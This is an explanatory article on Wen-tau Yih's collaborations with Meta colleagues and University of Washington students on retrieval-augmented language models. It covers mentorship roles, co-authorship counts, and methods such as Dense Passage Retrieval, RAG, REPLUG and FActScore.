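# Wen-tau Yih's mentorship and collaborations in retrieval-augmented language model research

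## Who is Wen-tau Yih, and who worked with him at Meta?

Wen-tau Yih (who also publishes as Scott Yih) is a computer scientist who studies how machines find and use written information. He is a research scientist in Seattle at FAIR, the fundamental research lab of Meta (formerly Facebook), and an affiliate professor at the University of Washington. Much of his work since 2020 concerns language models that retrieve documents before answering. His co-authors include Meta colleagues, professors, and a series of University of Washington doctoral students who worked at Meta for months or years while finishing their degrees.

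### Language models, hallucinations and retrievers

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. It answers a question by making that prediction repeatedly. Its knowledge of the world is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and researchers call this parametric knowledge. Nobody can correct a fact in the weights the way an editor corrects an encyclopedia entry.

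A language model can write fluently and still hallucinate, which means stating something that is false or that its sources do not support. Sewon Min, one of the researchers discussed below, explained in an interview with the computing society ACM (2025) that models memorise facts about famous people well because those facts appear often in training text. When a subject is obscure and rarely appears there, a model tends to produce something plausible instead. Min had asked ChatGPT, without access to a search engine, which restaurants in Seoul hold three Michelin stars. It named one that had two stars and another that had closed, and gave made-up opening hours. A 2025 article would have given the right answer, a single restaurant called Mingles.

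Akari Asai, another of the students, adds two difficulties in her doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Scaling* (2025). A model's knowledge becomes outdated after training, and a reader can seldom trace an answer back to a source worth checking.

The obvious remedy is to look things up, which requires a retriever, the component that searches a collection of documents (the datastore) for passages relevant to a query. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) defines a retriever as a function R: (q, C) → C_F, which takes a question q and a collection C and returns a much smaller set C_F of k passages. In the paper's experiments, C held about 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia, and k was typically between 20 and 100. A second component then reads the k passages and finds the answer. When that component is a language model, the whole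 system is a retrieval-augmented language model.

Retrieval should help in several ways. A rare fact needs to appear only once in the datastore, whereas a model might need to see it many times in training to memorise it. Updating the system means swapping documents, which takes far less compute than retraining. Readers can also check the retrieved passage. But the system can still fail if the retriever doesn't find a passage that contains the answer, if the passage is false or out of date, or if the model follows its parametric knowledge when the two disagree.

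### Yih's career

Yih received his doctorate from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in 2005 and went straight to Microsoft Research, where he stayed until 2017. He then spent two years as a principal research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, before moving to Meta. These dates come from Yih's personal page. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society in language processing, made him a fellow in 2024.

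Yih's early work included email spam filtering, keyword extraction and the relevance of search advertisements, according to his Meta AI profile, *Scott Wen-tau Yih*. Two interests from his Microsoft years are more relevant to his later work. One was turning text into vectors, lists of numbers that place similar meanings close together. His 2011 paper on compact text representations for retrieval won a best paper award, and in 2013 he, Tomáš Mikolov and Geoffrey Zweig showed that simple arithmetic on word vectors captures relationships between words. The other interest was question answering, where his work included WikiQA (2015), a test set that pairs real questions with sentences from Wikipedia.

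The 2020 Dense Passage Retrieval paper combined these interests in a method that searches by comparing learned vectors. Karpukhin and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by Yih as an earlier use of one of their training techniques, so some of what he brought to the Meta collaborations predates them all.

Yih also worked with Luke Zettlemoyer, a professor at the University of Washington, before joining Meta. The computer science bibliography dblp lists two papers from 2018 that they co-wrote on Yih's page, which is titled *Scott Yih*. On his faculty page, Zettlemoyer now describes himself as both a professor and a senior research director at Meta. He advised or co-advised three of the four students described below, which makes it harder to say how much any one senior person contributed to their work.

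### Interns and visiting researchers

Asai held both an internship, which usually lasts some months, and a visiting post, which lasts longer and runs alongside the degree.

Asai's *Curriculum Vitae* lists her as a research intern at FAIR from July 2022 to February 2023, with Yih and Sebastian Riedel. Two joint papers about training better retrievers came out as preprints during the internship. She returned in September 2023 as a visiting student researcher, this time with only Yih listed, and was also head teaching assistant for two University of Washington courses that autumn and winter. A version of the CV from around the start of 2025 still lists the visiting post as current, so it lasted well over a year. She moved to Ai2 in July 2025.

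Weijia Shi stayed longer. She writes that she spent two and a half years of her doctorate as a visiting researcher at Meta, "working closely with" Yih and Mike Lewis. Her university advisers are Zettlemoyer and Noah Smith. Her work with Yih includes REPLUG, a method for adding retrieval to a language model without changing the model.

Rulin Shao started as a FAIR intern in June 2024 and became a visiting researcher that September, working with Yih and Lewis. Shao's university advisers are Pang Wei Koh and Zettlemoyer.

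The labels are not strict. Min describes each of her periods at Meta as "visiting researcher/research intern", and one lasted almost two years.

### What the students say about mentorship

Asai gives the fullest account, though it is short. On her homepage, she says she was at Meta "under the supervision of Dr. Wen-tau Yih". In her dissertation acknowledgments, she thanks him for "unwavering mentorship and support" throughout her time at FAIR.

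That is good evidence that Yih mentored Asai and that she valued it, but it shows little about what he did, because she does not describe his guidance and acknowledgments tend to be generous. She thanks more than a dozen senior people in the same pages. She gives her adviser, Hannaneh Hajishirzi, a long paragraph for six years of teaching her how to think and how to run projects. She credits Koh's close mentorship with profoundly shaping her growth, and thanks three academics at other universities, including Danqi Chen, for "outstanding mentorship". Yih did not sit on her dissertation committee. He seems to have been her principal mentor at Meta and one of several overall.

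Shi and Shao write only that they worked with Yih and Lewis, and neither uses the word "mentor." Because they held visiting posts, it is reasonable to call them Yih's mentees, but it is just as reasonable to call them Lewis's.

### Sewon Min's position

Min wrote as many papers with Yih as Shi did, but her curriculum vitae of November 2023 lists Zettlemoyer, not Yih, as her host at Meta (Min, 2023). It lists him for all three of her periods there: October 2019 to August 2020, April 2021 to March 2023, and June to December 2023. UT Austin's *Sewon Min*, a profile from her student years, describes her as a part-time visiting researcher at Meta AI. The library record of her dissertation, *Rethinking Data Use in Large Language Models* (2024), lists Hajishirzi and Zettlemoyer as her advisers.

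Three of the papers Min wrote with Yih date from 2020, during or just after her first period at Meta: Dense Passage Retrieval, a paper on identifying the people and things that a question mentions, and one on re-ranking candidate answers. Yih is the last author on each, a place that in this field usually goes to the senior researcher, and Zettlemoyer is not an author on any of them. It seems likely that Yih directed much of Min's work that year, whoever her formal host was. But this is an inference from author lists, and Min's own account doesn't describe her as his mentee.

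Min, a visiting student, also mentored an employee. She lists Belinda Li, then a software engineer at Facebook, among the people she mentored between February and August 2020. Li became first author of the paper on identifying people and things in questions.

### Colleagues

Vladimir Karpukhin was the first-listed author of Dense Passage Retrieval. The paper lists him at Facebook AI with a company email address, whereas it lists Min, who was at the company for part of the same period, at the University of Washington with a university address. This suggests that Karpukhin was on the staff, though an address alone cannot distinguish a permanent employee from a student on a long placement. His eight joint works with Yih all first appeared in 2020 and 2021. On this evidence, he was a colleague, and there is no basis for calling him a mentee.

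Xilun Chen was probably a staff scientist at Meta who supervised their own projects. This is inferred from publication records, because dblp does not list co-authors' employers. Xilun Chen and Yih published together without a long break from late 2020 to October 2025. Xilun Chen is the last author on five of their joint papers, including the retriever papers CITADEL, DRAGON and DRAMA, and an intern would be unlikely to hold that senior position on five papers across four years. Yih is listed earlier on all five and seems to have had a supporting role on several.

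Danqi Chen was an outside academic partner and belonged to neither group. Zettlemoyer lists her as a postdoctoral researcher of his in 2019 who then became an assistant professor at Princeton, and Dense Passage Retrieval gives Princeton as her affiliation. She and Yih also taught a tutorial on question answering in 2020.

### Roles and joint works

The table lists each person's latest position on record, and the date of any record that is not current. "Joint works" is the number of works that person wrote with Yih, counting a preprint and its published version as one.

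| Person | Role | Dates at Meta, or of joint work | University adviser | Latest post on record | Joint works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akari Asai | Intern, then visiting student; supervised by Yih | July 2022–Feb 2023; from Sept 2023 | Hannaneh Hajishirzi | Carnegie Mellon, assistant professor (announced for fall 2026) | 5 |
| Weijia Shi | Visiting researcher with Yih and Lewis | Two and a half years | Luke Zettlemoyer, Noah Smith | Washington doctoral student; visiting researcher at Ai2 (June 2026) | 11 |
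| Rulin Shao | Intern, then visiting researcher with Yih and Lewis | From June 2024; visiting from Sept 2024 | Pang Wei Koh, Luke Zettlemoyer | Washington doctoral student; visiting researcher at Meta (2024–25) | 7 |
| Sewon Min | Part-time visiting researcher; host Zettlemoyer | Three periods, Oct 2019–Dec 2023 | Hannaneh Hajishirzi, Luke Zettlemoyer | UC Berkeley, assistant professor; Ai2 research scientist (June 2025) | 11 |
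| Vladimir Karpukhin | Colleague, probably staff | Joint work 2020–2021 | None known | Facebook AI (2020) | 8 |
| Xilun Chen | Colleague, probably staff | Joint work 2020–2025 | None known | Not on record | 21 |
| Danqi Chen | Outside academic partner | Joint work 2020–2024 | Not a student at the time | Princeton (2020) | 4 |

The counts come from the dblp list as of February 2026, and later papers don't change them. The ACL Anthology's *Wen-tau Yih* page lists a 2026 conference paper with Xilun Chen, but dblp already had it as a preprint. *CONFRAG* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists Yih as an author but none of the seven.

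The seven totals add up to 67 but cover only 44 distinct works, because these people often wrote together. Those 44 are a little under half of the 92 or so works that dblp lists for Yih since 2020. Yih also had many collaborators outside the table. Over the same years, Zettlemoyer has 24 joint works with him and Barlas Oğuz, Karpukhin's co-author at Facebook AI, has 22, both more than anyone in the table. Yung-Sung Chuang, who is also not in the table, was first author on four papers with Yih, as many as Danqi Chen wrote with him in total. By number of joint works, Yih's closest collaborators were established researchers, followed by the visiting students.

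A co-authorship count also gives equal weight to very different kinds of work. The totals for Min, Karpukhin, Xilun Chen and Danqi Chen each include the report of a 2020 question-answering competition, which has 53 authors. Min and Danqi Chen helped organise the contest and Yih took part in it, so sharing that author list doesn't necessarily mean they worked with him. Without that report and the tutorial, Danqi Chen has two joint works with Yih instead of four. OpenScholar, which describes a system that answers questions from scientific papers, has 25 authors and adds one work each to the totals for Asai, Shi and Shao.

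Asai is first author on three of her five works with Yih, and Shi on four of her eleven, which suggests that the students led much of their work with him. But author lists don't show who had the idea, found the computing time, or advised against a bad experiment. Yih may also have influenced papers he didn't co-write. Self-RAG, a 2024 paper that trains a model to decide when to look something up, appeared while Asai held her visiting post at Meta. Yih is not among its five authors, and only the people involved could say whether his advice shaped it.

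## How did these collaborations make language models look things up?

Much of the joint work focused on training better retrievers, and some on connecting a retriever to a language model. Most of the later methods reuse the design of Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR, 2020).

### Dense Passage Retrieval

Before DPR, question-answering systems usually searched by keyword. The standard method, BM25, scores a passage by how many of the query's words it contains and gives rare words more weight. It needs no training, but it can't match different words that mean the same thing. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" One useful passage describes an actor's role as "the villain Sauron" without using the words "bad guy".

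DPR compares vectors instead. It uses two copies of BERT, a small language model from Google. One copy, the question encoder E_Q, turns the question q into a list of 768 numbers. The other, the passage encoder E_P, does the same for a passage p. The score is the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

DPR encodes questions and passages separately, so it can compute the vectors for all 21 million passages once and store them. A network that read the question and passage together could make finer judgments, but it would have to reread every passage for each question. Computing the vectors took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors, and building the search index took another 8.5 hours, compared with half an hour for BM25's index. DPR could then handle 995 questions a second.

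Training starts from questions that each come with a passage containing the answer. For a question q with a right passage p⁺ and several wrong passages p⁻, the loss is:

L = −log [ e^sim(q, p⁺) / ( e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻) ) ]

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right passage. Training adjusts both encoders to reduce the loss, which raises the right passage's score relative to the others.

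Training handles questions in batches, 128 at a time in the main experiments. For each question, the passages that belong to the other questions in the batch serve as wrong answers, so supplying them takes almost no extra work.

Suppose a batch has three questions, about the villain in *The Lord of the Rings*, the birthplace of the 8th Dalai Lama and a voice actor in *Family Guy*, each with its own passage. To use invented scores, the *Lord of the Rings* question might early in training score 2 with its own passage, 1 with the Dalai Lama passage and 3 with the *Family Guy* passage. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 20.09, so the right passage gets a probability of 7.39 / 30.20 = 0.24 and the loss is 1.41. If training moves the scores to 4, 1 and 2, the probability rises to 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.17. The other two questions go through the same calculation with the same three passages,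 making nine comparisons in total.

Passages about unrelated topics are easy to rule out, so Karpukhin's team added one harder wrong passage per question, a high-ranking BM25 result that didn't contain the answer. They tested this on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Training with 127 wrong passages from the same batch put the answer in the top 20 results for 73.0% of the development questions. Adding the BM25 passages raised that to 78.0%.

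The original comparison with BM25 somewhat overstated DPR's advantage. *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (2021) closely reproduced DPR's results but got higher BM25 scores on every test set. The table therefore includes the higher BM25 scores from *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021), a Meta paper by Xilun Chen (lead author), Lakhotia and colleagues, with Yih as last author. Each figure is the percentage of questions for which at least one of the top 20 passages contained the answer.

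| Test set | BM25, original | BM25, 2021 | DPR trained on this set | DPR trained on four sets (not SQuAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 62.9 | 78.4 | 79.4 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 76.4 | 79.4 | 78.8 |
| WebQuestions | 55.0 | 62.4 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9 | 80.7 | 79.8 | 89.1 |
| SQuAD | 68.8 | 71.1 | 63.2 | 51.6 |

DPR beats both versions of BM25 by a wide margin on Natural Questions and WebQuestions. On TriviaQA, it leads one version by about 12 points and the other by 3. It loses to both on SQuAD, probably because the question writers were looking at the passage and reused its words.

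Better retrieval also led to better answers. With the same kind of reader, the full system answered 41.5% of Natural Questions correctly using DPR and 32.6% using BM25. DPR needed only 1,000 question–passage pairs for training to beat BM25 on Natural Questions.

### Rare names and exact phrases

The SQuAD result pointed to a wider weakness, which Danqi Chen, a co-author of DPR, helped expose with her group at Princeton. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) turned facts from the database Wikidata into plain questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" It used 24 types of question, with up to 1,000 of each. BM25 found the answer in its top 20 passages 72.0% of the time, while DPR did so 49.7% of the time when trained on Natural Questions alone and 56.7% when trained on four datasets. On birthplace questions, DPR scored 25.4%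 and BM25 scored 75.3%.

DPR did well on famous names and much worse on obscure ones, while BM25 was less sensitive to fame. This is a problem because language models need a retriever most for obscure subjects.

Further training on birthplace questions raised DPR's score on that type to 73.9%, even though the names in the test hadn't appeared in the training questions. But its score on Natural Questions fell from 80.1% to 62.8%, and its average over all 24 question types reached only 56.2%.

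Xilun Chen, Yih and their co-authors were working on the same weakness at the time. Some researchers had argued that dense retrievers were inherently bad at matching exact words. Chen and colleagues answered by training a second dense model to imitate BM25. They used 37 million Wikipedia sentences as queries. For each one, ten of BM25's top-ranked passages counted as right and five lower-ranked ones as wrong, and the loss was the same as DPR's. They then joined the imitator's vectors to DPR's, so that the total score became:

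sim(q, p) = sim_DPR(q, p) + μ · sim_imitator(q, p)

The number μ sets how much weight the imitator gets. On the Princeton questions, the combined system, SPAR, scored 73.6%, or 74.0% when the imitator had trained on synthetic questions instead. In the same test, DPR scored 56.6% and BM25 scored 70.8%. The test averaged results slightly differently from the Princeton study. The imitator had learned to match words, because shuffling the words of each question lowered its score by only 0.1 points, compared with 8 points for DPR.

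SPAR is good evidence that dense vectors can carry keyword information. It is weaker evidence for giving up keyword search, since running DPR and BM25 side by side scored 73.3% on the same questions. SPAR also needs BM25 as a teacher, and its more accurate version doubles the size of DPR's index. Its practical advantage is that a single index replaces the separate DPR and BM25 indexes.

In *Dense Passage Retrieval: Is it Retrieving?*, Reichman and Heck (2024) later questioned what DPR's training teaches. They trained simple classifiers to pick the relevant one of two passages using BERT's internal activations. The classifiers were right 84% of the time with ordinary BERT's last layer and 82% with DPR's. They also overwrote facts in BERT before giving it DPR training. Of the facts they managed to remove, 81% to 100% were still missing afterwards, depending on the editing method.

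They conclude that DPR training makes existing knowledge easier to reach but doesn't add any, so BERT's knowledge limits what DPR can find. Their evidence comes from one small model and 284 questions. Missing knowledge probably doesn't fully explain the rare-name problem, because training on birthplace questions fixed most of it even though those questions didn't include the names used in the test.

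### Retrieval-Augmented Generation

DPR finds passages but doesn't write text. In May 2020, a month after DPR appeared, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) connected it to BART, a model with 400 million parameters that writes text. Yih and Karpukhin were among the paper's 12 authors.

Their system, RAG, doesn't rely on a single passage. It retrieves several, works out how likely an answer would be given each one, and adds up the results, weighting each passage by its retrieval probability:

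p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) · Π_i p(y_i | x, z, y_1 … y_(i−1))

Here x is the question, z is a retrieved passage, y is the answer, and y_i is the answer's i-th token (a word or part of a word). The weight p(z | x) comes from DPR's scores. For example, suppose one passage has a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3. If BART gives the answer "Sauron" a probability of 0.9 with the first passage and 0.2 with the second, the total probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A variant called RAG-Token computes a new sum for each token, so one answer can draw on several passages.

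Because the formula includes the retrieval weights, RAG can learn from questions and answers alone, without labels showing which passages are relevant. Training increases the weight of passages that make the right answer more likely. Lewis's team trained BART and the question encoder but kept the passage encoder fixed, which meant they didn't have to rebuild the index.

RAG answered 44.5% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 41.5% for the original DPR system and 34.5% for T5, an 11-billion-parameter model that answered without retrieval. RAG also gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained it, so it was still using knowledge stored in BART's parameters. When people compared 452 pairs of *Jeopardy!*-style clues, they judged RAG's clue more factual in 42.7% of cases and BART's in 7.1%.

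### Written instructions and varied training data

Asai's first projects at Meta returned to work on the retriever. A query doesn't always show what the searcher wants. Someone who types "implementing batch normalization in Python" may want an explanation, a similar question or some code. In *Task-aware Retrieval with Instructions*, Asai, Schick and colleagues (2022) added a written instruction to the query, such as "Retrieve a Wikipedia paragraph that answers this question." They trained their system, TART, on 37 datasets with an average of 3.5 instructions each. The training data included some wrong passages that matched the query but didn't follow the instruction.

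The benefit depended on the model's design. On BEIR, a collection of varied search tasks, the larger TART model scored up to 44.8, compared with 41.3 for a comparable system without instructions. (The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten.) The larger model reads the query and document together, so it can only re-rank a shortlist. The smaller model, which encodes them separately as DPR does, scored 37.4, slightly below the 38.0 of the retriever it started from.

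Retrievers that excelled on the kind of question they had trained on tended to do worse on other kinds, and some researchers thought only larger models could do well on both. *How to Train Your DRAGON* (Lin, Asai and colleagues, 2023) varied the training data instead. Sheng-Chieh Lin, an intern at Meta, and Xilun Chen contributed equally, and Asai was second author. DRAGON learned from 28 million queries, half of them sentences cut from documents and half machine-written questions. Five existing retrievers supplied the right and wrong passages, extending SPAR's idea of learning from a teacher.

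In a trial with three teachers, adding them one at a time worked better (49.3 on 13 BEIR tasks) than merging their rankings into one (46.6). The best DRAGON model scored 50.2, slightly above the 49.3 of a retriever with 40 times as many parameters.

### REPLUG

RAG involved retraining the language model. By 2023, outsiders could not do this with many of the best models, because companies such as OpenAI let people send text to the models but not inspect or change them. *REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) therefore left the model unchanged.

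REPLUG starts by retrieving the k documents whose vectors are most similar to the prompt x. It puts each document d in front of the prompt separately and runs the model once for each, which gives k predictions of the next token y. It then averages them, giving more weight to documents with a higher similarity score s(d, x):

p(y | x) = Σ_d λ(d, x) · p(y | d, x), where λ(d, x) = e^s(d, x) / Σ_d′ e^s(d′, x)

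This is the same sum that RAG-Token uses, applied to a model without retraining it. Handling the documents separately also avoids the limit on prompt length, but it requires running the model k times, ten in the main experiments.

The second part of the method trains the retriever to suit the language model. Shi's team took 800,000 stretches of text and split each one in half. For the first half, x, the retriever fetched 20 documents, and its scores gave a probability for each:

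P(d | x) = e^(s(d, x)/γ) / Σ_d′ e^(s(d′, x)/γ)

The language model then measured how likely the real second half, y, was with each document in front. Those likelihoods gave a second set of probabilities:

Q(d | x, y) = e^(p(y | d, x)/β) / Σ_d′ e^(p(y | d′, x)/β)

The constants γ and β control how heavily each set is weighted toward its top documents. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P ‖ Q), which measures how far P is from Q and is zero when they match. Training changes only the retriever, shifting weight from documents that looked relevant but didn't help the model predict the text to documents that did help. GPT-3 Curie, a mid-sized OpenAI model, scored the documents. Because the retriever kept changing, the team recomputed the vectors of all 36 million documents every 3,000 training steps.

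The two headline gains are relative improvements over the same models without retrieval. The first is in predicting text from the Pile, a collection that includes web pages, code and academic papers. The largest GPT-3 model scored 0.80 bits per byte alone (lower is better), 0.77 with REPLUG and 0.75 with the trained retriever, an improvement of 6.3%. The second is on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. OpenAI's Codex scored 68.3% alone, 71.4% with REPLUG and 71.8% with the trained retriever, a relative gain of 5.1%, or 3.5 percentage points.

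On Natural Questions, Codex scored 40.6% alone and 44.2% when other researchers put ten retrieved documents into one prompt. REPLUG raised Codex's score to 44.7%, or 45.5% with the trained retriever. Roughly three-quarters of the total gain therefore came from giving the model documents at all, and the rest from REPLUG's averaging and training.

The documents had to be relevant, since averaging over random ones made Curie's predictions worse. In the individual cases Shi and colleagues examined, REPLUG helped most with rare names, such as that of the poet Li Bai. They also point out that a user can't tell whether an answer came from the documents or from knowledge stored in the model's parameters. Shi and Yih's later work on context-aware decoding, covered in the next section, tries to make models rely more on the documents. Codex and GPT-3 are now several generations old, so REPLUG's figures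 don't show how much retrieval would improve a current model.

### Where retriever training stands

DPR and its early successors mostly trained on short factual questions. By 2025 people also wanted retrieval to help with problems that need reasoning, where the useful document may be a theorem or a worked solution that shares few words with the question. Queries in BRIGHT, a benchmark for this harder kind of search, average 194 tokens, compared with 20 in Natural Questions.

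*ReasonIR* (Shao, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors included Yih, Min and Zettlemoyer, kept essentially the same kind of loss as DPR but changed the training data. Given an educational document, a language model generated a difficult question that the document could help answer but that made sense without it. In a separate step, the model generated a wrong passage that looked relevant but didn't help answer the question. DPR had taken its hard wrong passages from BM25, but existing retrievers do so poorly on these questions that their mistakes make poor training examples. The model also generated queries of 300 to 2,000 words to train the retriever to use long queries.

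The resulting retriever, ReasonIR-8B, scored 24.4 on BRIGHT with the original queries. It reached 29.9 when GPT-4 rewrote the queries in more detail, and 36.9 when a language model also re-ranked the results. The last two scores were records at the time. Retrieval with ReasonIR also raised scores by 6.4% on MMLU and 22.6% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, relative to the same models without it. Those models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a larger one would probably have gained less.

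Newer retrievers have overtaken ReasonIR. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) reports a BRIGHT score of 26.3 for INF-Retriever-Pro, a model of similar size, and 24.4 for ReasonIR. In the paper's own tests, designed with AI search agents in mind, ReasonIR trailed by 13 to 14 points on average. LaSER, a retriever that does some internal reasoning before it produces a vector, scores 29.9 on BRIGHT in *Retrieval Grounding Latent Reasoning for Dense Retrieval* (2026). ReasonIR needed GPT-4's rewriting to reach about the same score.

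ReasonIR no longer leads, but its training data is still in use. The main baseline in *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) is a retriever with only 150 million parameters that its developer fine-tuned on that data. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) identifies data as one of three main lines of work, along with the choice of base model and the training objective.

Dense retrievers have improved a great deal on more ordinary searches. On TREC-COVID, a BEIR task made up of searches for pandemic research, the retriever that the smaller TART model started from scored 59.6 in 2022, below BM25's 65.6. *The Fusion Tax* (2026) reports the same BM25 score, but 89.2 for Qwen3-Embedding, a dense model from 2025. However, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding scores only 14.0 on BRIGHT in the latent-reasoning paper's tests.

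## How did they measure and reduce false statements?

A language model can still write something false even when a better retriever gives it more useful documents. A short answer is easy to mark right or wrong, but a biography of several paragraphs usually mixes true and false statements, and checking them all by hand is slow and expensive. Yih and his collaborators worked on ways to count false statements and to make models produce fewer of them.

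### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed grading a text one fact at a time. Yih, Lewis and Zettlemoyer were among the co-authors. The method splits a text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information. It checks each fact against a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. For a text y, a list of its facts A_y and a source C, the formula is:

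f(y) = (1 / |A_y|) · Σ_(a in A_y) 1[C supports a]

Here |A_y| is the number of facts, and the last term is 1 if the source supports fact a and 0 if it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all prompts except those it refuses to answer.

Suppose a model writes this biography: "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, was a physicist and chemist. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912. She taught at the University of Oxford and died in 1934." It contains ten facts.

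| Fact | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Curie's birthplace was Warsaw | Yes |
| Her birth year was 1867 | Yes |
| She was a physicist | Yes |
| She was a chemist | Yes |
| She won the Nobel Prize in Physics | Yes |
| The physics prize came in 1903 | Yes |
| She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry | Yes |
| The chemistry prize came in 1912 | No (1911) |
| She taught at the University of Oxford | No (Paris) |
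| She died in 1934 | Yes |

The biography scores 8/10, or 80%. Grading by sentence would give it 33%, because two of the three sentences contain an error. Sentences that mix true and false statements made up 40% of those ChatGPT wrote in the study. If the same model scored 40% on a second person and declined to write about a third, its FActScore would be 60%.

For the human evaluation, Min's team asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people, from famous to obscure. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, drafted the list of facts in each biography, and annotators corrected it. Other annotators compared the facts with Wikipedia. Each biography cost about $4 to check.

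InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which used a search engine, scored 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. PerplexityAI's fell by half, so search didn't solve the problem. Its citations were also a poor guide to accuracy, since they appeared in 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

The team also built an automatic version. InstructGPT splits the text into facts, a retriever fetches Wikipedia passages for each one, and a language model judges whether the fact is true. The passages bring the estimated score much closer to the human one. ChatGPT scored its own biographies at 90.1% from memory and 65.1% with passages, while human evaluators scored them at 58.3%. Some versions also hide each word of the fact in turn and estimate how likely that word is.

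The paper gives the estimator's error as under 2%. This is the gap between the estimated and human scores for a whole system, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. No single version of the estimator stayed under 2% for all three systems. The version using a small LLaMA model with both checks came within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but was 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI. The version using ChatGPT with retrieved passages came within 0.8 points for PerplexityAI, but was 6.8 points too high when scoring ChatGPT itself.

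Min and colleagues then ran the estimator on 6,500 biographies of 500 people, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. The biographies came from 12 models and one human-written set, though the paper describes all 13 sources as models. All 12 models scored well below the humans. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, although GPT-4 wrote 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT wrote 37.

### Criticism and later measures

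As the GPT-4 result suggests, FActScore's main weakness is that it ignores what a text leaves out. A biography that read only "Marie Curie was a physicist from Warsaw" would score 100%, more than the ten-fact version's 80%. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend publishing the number of facts and the refusal rate alongside the score. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe an extra penalty in the original score for answers with fewer than ten facts. This would lower the one-line biography's score, but not the score of a bland biography with eleven facts.

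The score also depends on the source, because "supported" means that Wikipedia backs a fact, which doesn't guarantee that the fact is true. Min's team re-examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts and found that the annotators had mislabelled three, typically when the information wasn't on the person's own Wikipedia page. In another case, Wikipedia had conflicting information about a film director's awards.

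Mohit Iyyer, a co-author of FActScore, later helped write a critique of it. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, object that FActScore treats every statement as something a source could confirm. That works for biographies, but many answers also contain advice, opinions and comparisons, such as "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape". Their measure, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and checks them with Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It also adds recall, an estimate of whether the answer contains enough:

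P = S / |C|, R = min(S / K, 1), F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

S is the number of supported claims and |C| is now the number of all extracted claims. K is the number of claims expected in a full answer, which Song's team set at the median across the models they tested. For biographies, K was 26. If VeriScore extracted the same ten facts about Curie, precision P would be 0.8, recall R would be 8/26 = 0.31, and the score would be 0.44. The one-line biography has two facts, both supported, so its precision would be 1, its recall 0.08, and its score 0.14.

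VeriScore has its own bias, since a short answer that fully covers the question loses points if other models write longer ones. A low score also doesn't prove that a text is false. When annotators compared 320 claims with search results, they found that the results supported 55% and contradicted only 3%. The results were inconclusive for the rest, often because the claims were too vague or no page connected their parts.

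*VeriFact* (2025) measures recall more directly, using a test set with lists of facts that a good answer should contain. Some of the lists come from highly rated Reddit answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

Good measures also need difficult questions. In *FACTORY*, Mingda Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that leading models with retrieval already scored over 90% for factual precision on LongFact, a popular test set. They also found faulty questions in older sets, including one about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which was signed in 1494, before the United States existed. Yih was the last author, and Xilun Chen was also on the team.

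The team built FACTORY by having language models write questions about Wikipedia topics and keeping those on which Llama models had a precision below 60%. Human annotators then fixed or rejected questions that were unanswerable, ambiguous or likely to go out of date. This left 10,156 prompts, including a "hard" set of 421.

Annotators checked samples of answers from six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Precision was about 75% on the full set and 60% on the hard one, even though every model had 20 retrieved passages. Some of the difficulty is deliberate, because the team chose prompts for the hard set on which Claude and GPT models scored around 50%.

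### Context-aware decoding

A model can have the right document and still answer from what it learned in training. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but when they asked how many times Argentina had won, LLaMA answered "Two".

Their remedy, context-aware decoding, compares the model's predictions with and without the document and amplifies the difference. It needs no training, but the model has to make two predictions for every token. Yih was the last author. The method chooses each token y_t using these probabilities:

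softmax[ (1 + α) · logit(y_t | c, x, y_<t) − α · logit(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

Here c is the document, x is the question and y_<t is the answer so far. A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

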